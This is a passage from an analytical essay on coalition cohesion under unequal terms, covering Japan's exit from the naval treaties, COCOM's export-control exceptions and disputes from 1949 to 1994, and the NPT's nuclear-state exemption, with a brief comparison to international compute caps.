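Historians disagree about how much the insult mattered. Steven Ward argues that when a rising power believes others will never grant it equal standing, moderates find it harder to defend cooperation and hardliners gain influence. Rohan Mukherjee makes a related argument about institutions that are closed to newcomers or treat them unfairly. Matsudaira gave them good evidence in 1934, when he told the American negotiator Norman Davis that Japanese hostility to the ratio came from the US Immigration Act of 1924, which had barred Japanese immigrants. He said people in Japan thought the act branded them an inferior race and saw the same judgement in the naval ratio. President Roosevelt called this explanation a "smoke screen".

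Oh objects that the timing is wrong. The Western powers rejected Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919, yet Japan signed the Washington treaty less than three years later. It took part at Geneva after the Immigration Act and signed again in 1930. Oh thinks Japan's leaders pursued status throughout the 1920s by giving up warships in exchange for a place among the leading powers, and that this policy lasted until the Depression destroyed public confidence in those leaders. The argument convincingly explains when the hardliners won, but it explains less about why they had wanted parity since 1921.

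Italy's position also suggests that a ranking can give a member a reason to stay. The treaty made Italy equal to France, and according to a November 1934 report in Papers Past, Italy was unlikely to support ending it because it would lose that parity. France's reaction to Japan's notice was "So much the better", according to Papers Past's *Full Security*.

Other explanations start from what Japan wanted to do with its fleet. The 1928 committee described the navy as a "silent power" that would deter the United States from obstructing Japanese policy in China. Kato Kanji told Hamaguchi that the Americans wanted Japan bound to an inferior ratio so that they could dominate China themselves. After Japan conquered Manchuria, American interference became a much more realistic prospect. In May 1934 Japan's ambassador suggested a joint declaration of policy, which the United States refused, as Hull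 (1934) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. A government planning to expand against American wishes had reason to want a bigger navy, no matter how politely the ratio was worded.

The navy also had interests of its own. In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that leaving was strategically rational for the navy as an institution, because its job was to oppose limits that endangered the country. Fatton faults the political system for letting the navy's view prevail over diplomacy. The Poverty Bay Herald's *To Be Renounced* (1934) reported "great rejoicings" among senior naval officers when the Privy Council approved withdrawal.

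Of the explanations set out earlier, the military version of the lost-sales explanation fits best, because the fleet faction objected to a rival's power. The faction's anger over equal submarine quotas is hard to explain otherwise. Resentment is probably the second-best explanation. It made the ratio easy to attack in public and helps to explain why Japan rejected 5:4:4. As the lost-sales explanation predicts, compensation worked for Kato Tomosaburo and the 1928 committee, who accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for the fortifications freeze, but it never satisfied Kato Kanji.

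The fleet faction had made the complaint from the beginning, so for them it was not simply a pretext. It may have been one for civilians who took it up in 1934, after the decision was effectively made. Almost no evidence supports the signal explanation, since nobody inferred from America's larger quota that battleships were harmless.

### Would equal ratios have kept Japan in?

Some evidence suggests that they would. Matsudaira told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that agreeing to parity in principle would make "a tremendous difference in Japan", according to an American record of the 1934 talks published by the U.S. State Department. Britain was exploring a compromise that would give Japan equality on paper but commit each country to a fixed building programme. Matsudaira doubted that his government would accept binding programmes. He didn't say whether it might announce a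 programme without promising to keep to it. Nobody found out, because Washington thought that further British exploration of a "middle course" would only encourage Japan.

Real parity would have given Japan command of the western Pacific, because the United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had an empire. Saito said that Japan would discard half its navy for a common maximum, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*. If Japan had halved its capital-ship allowance to 157,500 tons and the United States and Britain had come down to the same level, they would each have given up 70% of theirs, and Japan would have gone from three-fifths of American strength to equality.

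If Japan had been offered those terms, it would very likely have stayed in the treaty system, at least for some years. Another telegram published by the U.S. State Department records that the British prime minister said early in 1934 that England could never permit them. Equal ratios would have shifted the dissatisfaction to Britain and the United States, whose governments would have had to explain why they had no more ships than Japan despite having more territory to defend. Equality in name only might have delayed Japan's withdrawal, but I doubt it would have satisfied a navy that had rejected equality in submarines.

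### Tonnage and computing power

Like these treaties, a compute cap with national quotas would limit countable units and contain a ranking of countries that any newspaper could present as unfair. Limiting one kind of capability would also push competition into whatever the parties had left uncounted, as the battleship limits pushed it into cruisers and submarines.

Most of the differences between warships and computing power make a compute cap harder. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, while chips are small and a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Distance also made unequal fleets tolerable. A Japanese fleet three-fifths the size of America's could plausibly defend Japan's home waters, particularly with no fortified American base nearby, so a smaller share didn't have to mean less security. Distance doesn't give similar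 protection to a country with three-fifths of its rival's computing power.

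## COCOM's exceptions system, 1949 to 1979

COCOM's members granted exceptions in secret and for one sale at a time, whereas the naval ratios were public and applied to whole fleets. A government that felt unfairly treated under COCOM was therefore usually complaining about a particular sale.

Much of what outsiders know about the first thirty years comes from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress. COCOM began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its founding governments had a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously, but they probably never signed anything. Members had no legal duty to obey COCOM's decisions, and COCOM had no power to punish those that didn't.

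The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers, and had three parts. Members could sell goods in the first part to communist countries only if COCOM granted an exception. They could sell goods in the second part up to a fixed quantity, and goods in the third part if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. By one estimate that OTA reprinted, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in 1954 and stood at 149 in 1976.

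### A request goes to Paris and Washington

If a French firm wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Poland in 1977, the French government would ask COCOM for a one-time exception, which any other member could block by objecting. The other members had 18 days to take a position, and their representatives met every week in Paris to go through the outstanding requests. If a member wasn't ready, the case came up again two weeks later, and after that France could extend it week by week.

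In Washington the request went first to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade. Officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury then reviewed it, with advice from the CIA. They considered the machine's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether Poland could get something similar elsewhere. If they disagreed, the case went up to the deputy assistant secretaries and then to the assistant secretaries. The State Department could not answer COCOM without the Defense Department's consent. GAO examined this system in 1979 and concluded that the process could not produce answers within the 18-day deadline. It also found that some of the officials involved had never heard of the deadline. In the first half of 1977 the United States decided 41 of 202 requests by the first discussion date and another 31 within the two-week extension. The remaining 130, nearly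 two-thirds, took longer.

If the computer contained American parts, the French firm also needed a re-export licence from the United States, the only member that required one. In GAO's sample of 76 requests, the 28 that needed this licence took 189 days on average, and the rest took 57. Those averages exaggerate the usual delay, because the auditors included every rejection and withdrawal from the second half of 1977 but only a fifth of that year's approvals. Requests approved in 1977 took an average of 37 days with an American licence and 29 without.

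COCOM took about 20 days to process American requests, according to a report by President Carter printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *Export Administration Act* (1978). A European exporter who suspected favouritism could have cited that figure, but American applicants had already waited for their own agencies before their requests reached COCOM.

Governments could export less advanced goods without taking them to the Paris meeting and notify the other members afterwards. GAO put this trade at about $100 million a year, roughly half the value of the exceptions that went through the full procedure. Members were supposed to report it monthly, but only the major ones had reported at all since 1972, and their reports were 18 months late on average. As a result, members knew little about a large part of each other's exempt trade.

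### The Battle Act and falling American aid

In the early years the United States could threaten to withdraw aid. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, usually called the Battle Act, provided for ending military, economic and financial assistance to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. The president could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security.

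The United States never cut off aid to an ally as a penalty for breaking the embargo. Exceptions helped it avoid doing so, because once COCOM had approved an ally's sale, the president had grounds for exempting that ally from the penalty and continuing its aid.

The threat weakened as the aid shrank. According to OTA, the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, when Western Europe's trade with the East was $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to $2.5 billion. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* records that Congress repealed the act in 1979. If aid had been the only thing holding COCOM together, all of it should have failed soon after 1955, but only one part did.

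### The China differential

During the Korean War the members had restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. They ran the extra controls through a separate China Committee, and officials called the gap between the two lists the "China differential". It widened in 1954, when COCOM shortened the Soviet list. The differential treated two buyers unequally rather than two members, but it mainly hurt members that wanted to trade with China. The United States gave up more than any other member by banning that trade completely, but it did so by choice.

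Members at first used exceptions to avoid the differential. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, put the China exceptions at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956, and warned that they had "seriously weakened" the controls. When exceptions surged in late 1956, governments relied most on a procedure that required them only to notify other members after a sale, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957).

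The United States may have encouraged this unintentionally. It agreed to review the China list after talks with Britain early in 1956, and American diplomats soon worried that allies had mistaken the review for a change of policy. The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* acknowledged that uncertainty about members' policies might have made the committees less vigorous. The signal explanation predicts this effect, but the evidence here is only American officials' guess about their allies' reasoning.

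On 7 May 1957 France proposed ending the differential within a year. The United States offered to remove many items from the China list if members tightened control of the rest. By 23 May the United States and a majority of the members had accepted a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. A week later the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc and would stay in the control system (Hansard 1957). Lloyd thought the other governments had been waiting for Britain's decision, and he expected most of them to follow it.

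Norway did so within days, Time reported. The other members agreed to the change because they thought they had no alternative, according to GAO. The United States kept its own embargo, although Eisenhower told reporters on 5 June that he saw little advantage in maintaining the differential, according to an editor's note to *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957).

The sequence resembles Granovetter's riot in that one government acted and others followed, but it affected only the China controls, and the Soviet controls stayed in place. Under the grades of erosion set out earlier, Britain's act was announced non-compliance, and its partners then changed the rule to match it.

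Britain argued that the controls should treat Russia and China equally. Its government thought it "farcical" that goods could go to Russia but not to China, according to The Press' *Trade With China* (1957). The CIA counted seven governments that objected on principle to stricter controls on China than on Russia. It noted that Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, four of the seven, applied the strongest pressure, largely because of their commercial interests.

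Britain wanted the Soviet Union and China treated equally only if it meant more trade, much as Japan's admirals had placed no value on equality in submarines. In March, Secretary of State Dulles had said Washington was considering adding a few items to the Soviet list and then using that list for China too, which would have treated the two countries equally. In April, Caccia reminded Washington in *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia)* that Britain had said merely moving items from the China list to the Soviet one would not be generally acceptable. The letter also described a motion by more than 100 members of parliament deploring the damage to British exports.

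Lost sales therefore explain the British decision better than resentment does, although Britain lost most of those sales to the embargo itself, not to an exempted rival. Britain also had a sound practical argument that didn't depend on fairness, because China could already get most of the goods by other routes. The CIA estimated that lowering the controls to the Soviet level would save China only about $35 million a year in transport costs and inflated prices.

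### Who got the exceptions

The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Inflation accounts for some of the increase but not most of it. Exports from COCOM members to the embargoed countries also grew, from $4 billion in 1965 to $32 billion in 1975, according to Carter's report to the House Committee on International Relations, and exceptions remained below 1% of these exports.

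| Year | Requests approved | American requests among them | Requests refused | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 | not given | 12 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,646 | not given | 22 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 884 | 432 | 36 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 836 | 358 | 31 | $214 million |

The United States had the longest control list of any member and also made about half of all requests for exceptions. OTA thought this ironic and suggested that computers were the reason. Computers made up more than half of the exceptions by value in most years, and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. In 1977, however, West Germany had more approved sales than the United States, $64 million compared with $55 million.

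COCOM refused 31 requests in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those cases, and none of the refused requests was American. This was partly because the United States had no reason to object to requests that its own agencies had just approved. Those agencies also rejected applications from American firms before they reached COCOM. They refused to let several firms sell equipment for making integrated circuits, even though the technology was at least ten years old.

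Most American objections to other members' sales had plausible security reasons. The disputed sales included a $5.6 million transistor production line for the Soviet Union, a furnace that could have made alloys for weapons, and four shipments of nickel powder. In 1977, COCOM refused about 6% of the requests it decided from members other than the United States. Exporters also had to revise or withdraw some of their other requests, so the refusal rate understates how often American objections blocked or changed a sale.

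### Complaints from both sides

OTA also collected opinions from officials and business people in the United States, West Germany, France and Japan. It did not try to question a representative sample and called the results "impressionistic", but it found the answers strikingly uniform.

American executives believed that US allies defined military significance too narrowly, so that communist customers got the technology anyway and American firms lost the sales. They often accused French, Japanese and West German firms of evading the rules, sometimes with their governments' help, and frequently cited the sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland. OTA's research confirmed that the allies' policies were more liberal, but the evidence of cheating was mostly anecdotal. Governments kept known violations quiet, and some others went unnoticed for years, such as Toshiba's sale of milling machines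 to the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

West German officials complained mainly about American delays, re-export licences and sudden changes of policy. In July 1978 Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, but he reversed the decision in April 1979. French officials suspected commercial motives. They said American companies could sell through European subsidiaries while the US government held up French competitors' re-export licences.

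French officials criticised Carter's refusal even though a French firm eventually won the TASS contract. French companies relied on American components, so the officials had reason to worry that a president might block the next French sale just as abruptly.

The Kaliningrad affair shows how hard it was to prove a commercial motive. In 1973 a West German company arranged to build a $600 million nuclear power station in Kaliningrad for the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in COCOM, citing the lack of international inspections, and the project collapsed in 1976. The official reason was a failure to agree on supplying the station's electricity to West Berlin. Many people suspected that Washington was protecting Westinghouse, an American competitor, but OTA pointed out that a ban would also have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union.

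Better evidence that the suspicion was widespread comes from the American government. In his report to the House Committee on International Relations, Carter admitted that allies "understandably complain" about apparent American commercial advantage, though he denied that it was intended. According to GAO, some members had begun by 1979 to blame the delays on bureaucracy instead, but they kept complaining. If favouritism had been their main grievance, this more innocent explanation should have calmed them, but their exporters were still losing time and sometimes customers.

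### Did exceptions weaken COCOM or preserve it?

One reading of this record is that exceptions spread by imitation until nobody took the embargo very seriously. Exceptions could spread this way because American reviewers tried to treat foreign requests consistently with similar American ones. Carter's report said many of the American requests were "breaking new ground", and each such approval made it harder to refuse an ally the same thing. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes governments in the 1970s competing for Chinese orders while cooperating to approve one another's exceptions. Wallerstein and Snyder call the COCOM of those years "semi-moribund".

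But during détente the United States and its allies all wanted more trade with the East, so exceptions would probably have increased even without imitation. Some exceptions also made up for an outdated list. After the members revised the list, new requests fell from 1,276 in 1975 to 926 in 1976, and rose only to 981 in 1977. If each exception had reliably led to more, the revision should not have reduced requests so much. Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that controls tend to expand over time and that the expansion encourages members to defect. If so, many exceptions resulted from the list being too long.

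Exceptions may instead have kept members in COCOM by giving them a permitted way to make the sales they cared about most. A government that lost a vote could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years, which is few for an organisation that couldn't punish its members. The true number of sales made over other members' objections was probably higher, because governments sometimes kept a difficult case away from COCOM and settled it privately among senior officials, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

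Members also had reasons to stay in COCOM that were unrelated to exceptions. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, and it went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. It received no exemption, and it lost business to Britain, Italy and Japan, which went on selling pipe. West German businesses protested loudly, but the government remained in COCOM. OTA noted that the United States had more political influence over West Germany than over its other allies.

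All the governments that OTA studied wanted to keep weapons from the Soviet Union anyway. Japan could also use COCOM's list as an excuse when a communist neighbour asked for something it preferred not to sell.

The second reading seems better for the 1970s, and the first for the China controls before 1957. One reason may be that the China exceptions of 1956 mostly needed no one else's approval, whereas the larger exceptions of the 1970s needed every member's, including that of the most reluctant. This explanation is tentative, because the commercial pressure to trade with China was unusually strong in 1956. But the members could still act together. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, they agreed to stop proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union, as Wallerstein and Snyder record.

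China remained the most sensitive subject. In 1969 the members had introduced a smaller differential, which denied China the simplified licensing that the Soviet Union received for 42 items, and by March 1975 they had lifted this restriction for every item except computers, according to Gong. By 1979 West German officials feared that COCOM might disintegrate if it began to favour China. They told OTA that in their view it could survive only by treating all communist countries alike. French officials agreed that special treatment for China would make a mockery of the organisation's purpose, though they also had a commercial reason to object, since France sold more to the Soviet Union. The members did favour China in the 1980s, but COCOM lasted until 1994.

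## COCOM's disputes over double standards, 1980 to 1994

After the invasion of Afghanistan, COCOM's members agreed to stop proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union. This put all their exporters under the same rule, but only for goods on COCOM's lists. The allies resisted an American proposal to embargo complete industrial plants worth more than $100 million, according to *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies study by a panel of American experts. The worst quarrel of the decade began over goods that COCOM didn't control.

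### Grain and the gas pipeline

President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, at some cost to American farmers. Reagan lifted that embargo in April 1981. When Poland's government declared martial law in December, Reagan stopped American firms from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence, while American grain exports to the Soviet Union continued. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) notes that several European countries had already signed contracts to help build the pipeline.

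British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said the policy was causing layoffs in an already struggling economy, and complained, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister called it economic warfare against allies. Lind and Mastanduno record that the British were also furious about what they saw as a double standard, because the United States was selling wheat to the Soviet Union while wanting them to boycott it. The Reagan administration replied that grain sales used up Soviet hard currency, whereas gas exports would earn it. The distinction was real, but acting on it put most of the policy's cost on European manufacturers and spared American farmers.

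European governments told their firms to ignore the ban and fulfil their contracts. Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982.

The Europeans were defying an American law that claimed authority over their companies, but they had broken no COCOM rule. Washington had proposed adding oil and gas equipment to COCOM's list after martial law began, and the allies had resisted. Within COCOM, the erosion therefore went no further than complaint.

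Lost business explains the European defiance better than the American grain sales do. The grain sales probably did not cause the defiance, but mainly made the American position harder to defend. Talks about the pipeline had begun before Reagan lifted the grain embargo, so European governments had wanted the project while American farmers were still giving up sales. In 1962 West Germany had cancelled its pipe contracts at American request even though its neighbours went on selling, so unequal treatment had not been enough to make it refuse.

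### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the French machines

According to Lind and Mastanduno's account of the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, Toshiba at first refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment in violation of COCOM's rules.

The Soviet navy wanted the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring led by the American John Walker had revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, as Wrubel (1989) explains in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. Early in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation.

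The parties negotiated five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine would supply four milling machines through its usual export broker, C. Itoh. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, would supply the computers that guided them. Both manufacturers would pay Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

COCOM prohibited the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines that could shape propellers 30 feet across, for a total of $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg, which supplied computers for the machines, told Norwegian officials that the computers were for less sophisticated machinery. Both governments approved the exports. Two of the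 machines were in place at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, which it described to the ministry as drilling equipment.

A Wako Koeki employee eventually reported the sales in a letter, though accounts differ on whether it went to COCOM or to the Japanese ministry. Japan rejected American allegations twice in 1986 and admitted a violation only in mid-1987, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal.

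The evidence about the French machines is weaker than the evidence about Toshiba's sale. Toshiba's lawyers reported that its staff had seen equipment from the French company Forest Line while installing Toshiba's own machines in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba was then fighting a proposed ban on its products in the United States, so it had a strong interest in sharing the blame. The 1983 sighting also can't explain a contract negotiated in 1981.

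But the French sales may well have come first. Forest Line's parent company knew of no illegal sale but did not rule out one in the 1970s. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* that a Norwegian police investigation had found that several European companies, including Forest Line, had conspired to divert technology to the Soviets since the 1970s. Lind and Mastanduno quote the French government's excuses that the machines were only "slightly above" COCOM's limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that COCOM "did not work very well" anyway.

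If Toshiba did change its mind because of the French sales, the signal explanation fits the timing best. The company was already giving up the Soviet business when it refused, and its belief about whether others were doing the same then changed. Some employees later justified the sale by saying that other countries were also violating the rules, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. The lost-sales explanation also accounts for part of the decision, since a French competitor would now have won the order if Toshiba had refused it. Resentment explains little, because Toshiba Machine gave up nothing to make a point about fairness.

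Toshiba, though, was responding to French cheating, not an exemption. A sale that COCOM had openly approved would not have shown that the French were breaking the rules, so the affair is only indirect evidence about exemptions.

Companies that obeyed the rules could also lose business. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then asked COCOM for an exception because the Soviets could get the presses from France. Wrubel reports that France had exported the machines without asking COCOM and had never admitted supplying anything comparable. COCOM therefore rejected the request, and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

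### Punishing Toshiba

The US government first suspended Toshiba's and Kongsberg's blanket permission to buy American goods and made the companies seek approval case by case, Tech Monitor reported. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. The administration opposed sanctions and argued that working with allies to improve COCOM would achieve more, but Congress included sanctions in the trade act of August 1988. The final sanctions were milder than the Senate's. For three years, they barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and excluded their parent companies from most federal contracts.

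Toshiba's lawyers complained that Washington had not singled out the British, French and German companies that had also sold strategic equipment. If resentment of unequal punishment had determined Japanese policy, Japan should have become less cooperative. Instead it tightened its controls:

- It raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five.
- It allowed the trade ministry to ban offenders from exporting for up to three years instead of one.
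- It planned to increase the number of export inspectors from 34 to 80.
- It offered COCOM more money.

The ministry also barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed a stricter export law.

Japan cooperated partly under pressure. Toshiba had $2.3 billion of annual American sales at risk, and other Japanese exporters could imagine being next. Japanese officials may not have been innocent victims of the fraud either. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports of a trade ministry memo advising Toshiba on how to evade COCOM's rules. But whatever the mixture of embarrassment and fear, Japan ended up with stronger controls than before, even though it had grounds to feel singled out.

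### Better terms for China

In 1979 West German officials warned that COCOM might disintegrate if it began to favour China. In 1985 the members nevertheless raised, at American initiative, the technical level at which exports to China needed COCOM's review, while keeping the stricter level for the Soviet bloc. Officials called the new threshold the "China Green Line". The members also agreed to process exception requests for China faster. In 1988 and 1989 COCOM received about 1,500 exception cases a year. The United States submitted nearly half of them, and many of those concerned China, according to interviews in the 1991 National Academies study.

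Complaints followed, but COCOM stayed together. American business representatives in Frankfurt told the study's interviewers in 1990 that Germans generally felt China was getting better treatment than Eastern Europe. A group of British electronics and telecommunications companies asked their government to give the Soviet Union and its allies the same terms as China, as one would expect of exporters who wanted more sales. Someone who objected to the inequality itself might have been equally satisfied if COCOM had restored the old restrictions on China.

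The West German prediction seems to have failed partly because the Green Line distinguished between customers rather than members, so any member's firms could use it. In 1957 Britain had rebelled against controls that reduced its exporters' trade by treating China more strictly than the Soviet Union. The 1985 preference for China was just as unequal, but it let exporters sell more. China had also become less threatening to the West, as the 1987 National Academies panel noted, so members had a security reason to treat it differently.

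### Anger about re-export licences

American re-export licences caused much wider resentment than the preference for China. French and West German officials had already complained about them in the 1970s, and the 1987 panel met strong opposition to them in every European and Asian country it visited. The panel judged the intensity of feeling "disproportionate to the burden that foreign companies currently bear". Many foreign companies ignored the licence requirement, especially when the American content was small.

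The panel traced the anger to sovereignty and mistrust. Allies thought Washington had no right to regulate their companies, and they saw the controls as a sign that it doubted their willingness to protect shared secrets. This is the best evidence in COCOM's history for the resentment explanation, because people objected strongly to a rule that had so far placed little burden on them. The evidence is imperfect because the panel added that the burden could become substantial if the United States enforced the rule, so some companies may have been worrying about that future burden.

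Politicians shared the resentment. In February 1986 the European Parliament proposed considering a court ruling on whether COCOM's rules were compatible with the European Community's founding treaty. It also advised member states to pass laws like Britain's, which blocked American restrictions from applying to British companies.

Some suspicions of favouritism were less well supported. People abroad often thought the United States requested so many exceptions to get American firms into the market first, but the panel looked for evidence of this and found none. The panel was American, so it was not an ideal judge of American conduct, but it was quite willing to criticise its own government's policy.

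British and French businesses were still angry when a second panel held its interviews in 1990. British industrialists called American unilateral controls "damned interference" with trade. French companies complained that the regulations were available only in English, helped American firms to keep their technological lead, and had forced foreign firms to design American components out of their products. They also said that the United States was expanding its own trade with the Soviet Union while restricting theirs, much as the British had complained about wheat in 1982.

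In January 1988 COCOM's members set up a working group to establish a common standard for licensing and enforcement, and in June 1990 they promised to meet it fully by April 1991. They were also working on licence-free trade among themselves and agreed to replace the industrial list with a new "core list". The United States had begun to allow most re-exports to and between COCOM countries without its prior approval. The 1991 study shows that agreement was still incomplete because members wanted to decide for themselves which goods and destinations to exclude from licence-free trade.

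A common standard could reduce resentment without compensating anyone. If every member enforced the controls equally well, Washington would have less reason to check the others' work. But the decline of the Soviet threat also made these reforms easier, so it is hard to know how much the complaints contributed to them.

### Was COCOM coming apart?

Lind and Mastanduno trace COCOM's disputes to American efforts to control more than the allies thought necessary. In the 1980s, for example, the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were already on sale worldwide. As the controls expanded, the allies enforced them less willingly, and American firms lost business to European and Japanese competitors. Washington then tried to impose its rules on foreign companies, which angered the allies further.

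They emphasise that this happened under favourable conditions. COCOM's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of their trade.

The 1987 panel saw many of the same problems but thought COCOM had become stronger. It found no major disagreement over the principle of denying the Soviet Union militarily useful technology. In January 1982 the members held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. More high-level meetings followed in April 1983, only months after the pipeline sanctions ended, and in February 1985. The members expanded the control list to cover more technologies, including robotics, software and chipmaking equipment. They also settled a ten-year dispute about computers by releasing the less powerful ones from control. Spain joined COCOM in 1985.

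The two accounts differ partly because they measure different things. Lind and Mastanduno ask whether controls kept technology from the Soviet Union, and much of it clearly got through. The Defense Department estimated that the American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But a CIA official attributed about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands to intelligence operations, and spies would have stolen designs however fairly COCOM's members treated one another.

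The panel's milder reading of whether members were abandoning COCOM is more convincing, because governments that had openly defied Washington over the pipeline later agreed with it on stricter common controls. Lind and Mastanduno have a stronger case about quiet non-compliance, which the panel also feared. The panel found that few members checked how customers in other Western countries used controlled goods, and it warned that controls would gradually lose credibility if allies strongly objected to them. Formal agreements could therefore have become stricter while enforcement remained poor.

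### Why COCOM closed

No member left COCOM between the pipeline dispute and the punishment of Toshiba, when the coalition should have been in most danger if unfairness had been destroying it. COCOM closed only after the Soviet Union dissolved.

By the time of the 1990 interviews, West Europeans no longer believed that the Warsaw Pact might invade, and many wanted to sell the Soviet Union telecommunications equipment to help Gorbachev's economic reforms. Germans in particular saw a large potential market in the East. Yet almost none of the people interviewed wanted to abolish export controls. Most wanted to limit them to a much shorter list of very advanced technologies, and they complained bitterly about American re-export rules.

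In November 1993 the 17 members agreed to end COCOM and negotiate a new arrangement, and COCOM closed on 31 March 1994. They planned to keep coordinating controls, so it is unlikely that resentment had driven them apart. The end of the Soviet threat explains both why COCOM closed when it did and why its members closed it together.

Old grievances probably had more influence on what replaced COCOM. The 1987 panel had warned that the unanimity rule let one member keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control. British and French officials still told the 1991 study's interviewers that COCOM should keep deciding its lists by consensus, and the British thought only consensus would keep competition fair. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996, kept consensus for the control lists but gave no member a veto over another's sales, a power the United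 States had used more than any other member.

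## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms and the exemption for India

Almost every country has joined the NPT despite its exemption for five nuclear powers, which makes it the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks exemptions break up coalitions. In 2008 the countries that sell nuclear technology granted another exemption to India, which had stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons. If special treatment for others drives members out, some countries should have left the treaty after that decision.

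### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this definition. The treaty counts any other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

The non-nuclear members must renounce nuclear weapons under Article II and accept safeguards under Article III. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material and facilities for diversion to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards.

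The other members got two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all parties to help one another develop it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and the five nuclear-weapon states have usually read it as requiring them to negotiate but not to reach an agreement. The International Court of Justice disagreed in a 1996 advisory opinion, holding that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

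Some of the countries that gave up most were slow to join. West Germany and Italy ratified only in 1975, and Japan in 1976. They worried, among other things, that inspectors would visit their reactors but not those of American and British competitors, who might gain a commercial advantage. In 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection. This did little to prevent proliferation, since both countries already had the bomb, but it spread the burden more evenly and was, in the terms used earlier, compensation for lost sales.

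### Complaints since 1995

The treaty's first term was 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. That decision gave the non-nuclear members their best chance to demand faster disarmament. In 1995 the members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), a summary of the treaty's terms.

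In exchange, the non-nuclear members got further promises, including a goal of completing a nuclear test ban by 1996 and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Arab states, led by Egypt, wanted the resolution because Israel had never joined the treaty and almost certainly had nuclear weapons. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. The Middle Eastern zone does not exist either. The non-nuclear members had given up the power to let the treaty expire, so they could do little about this except complain at the treaty's review conferences, held roughly every five years.

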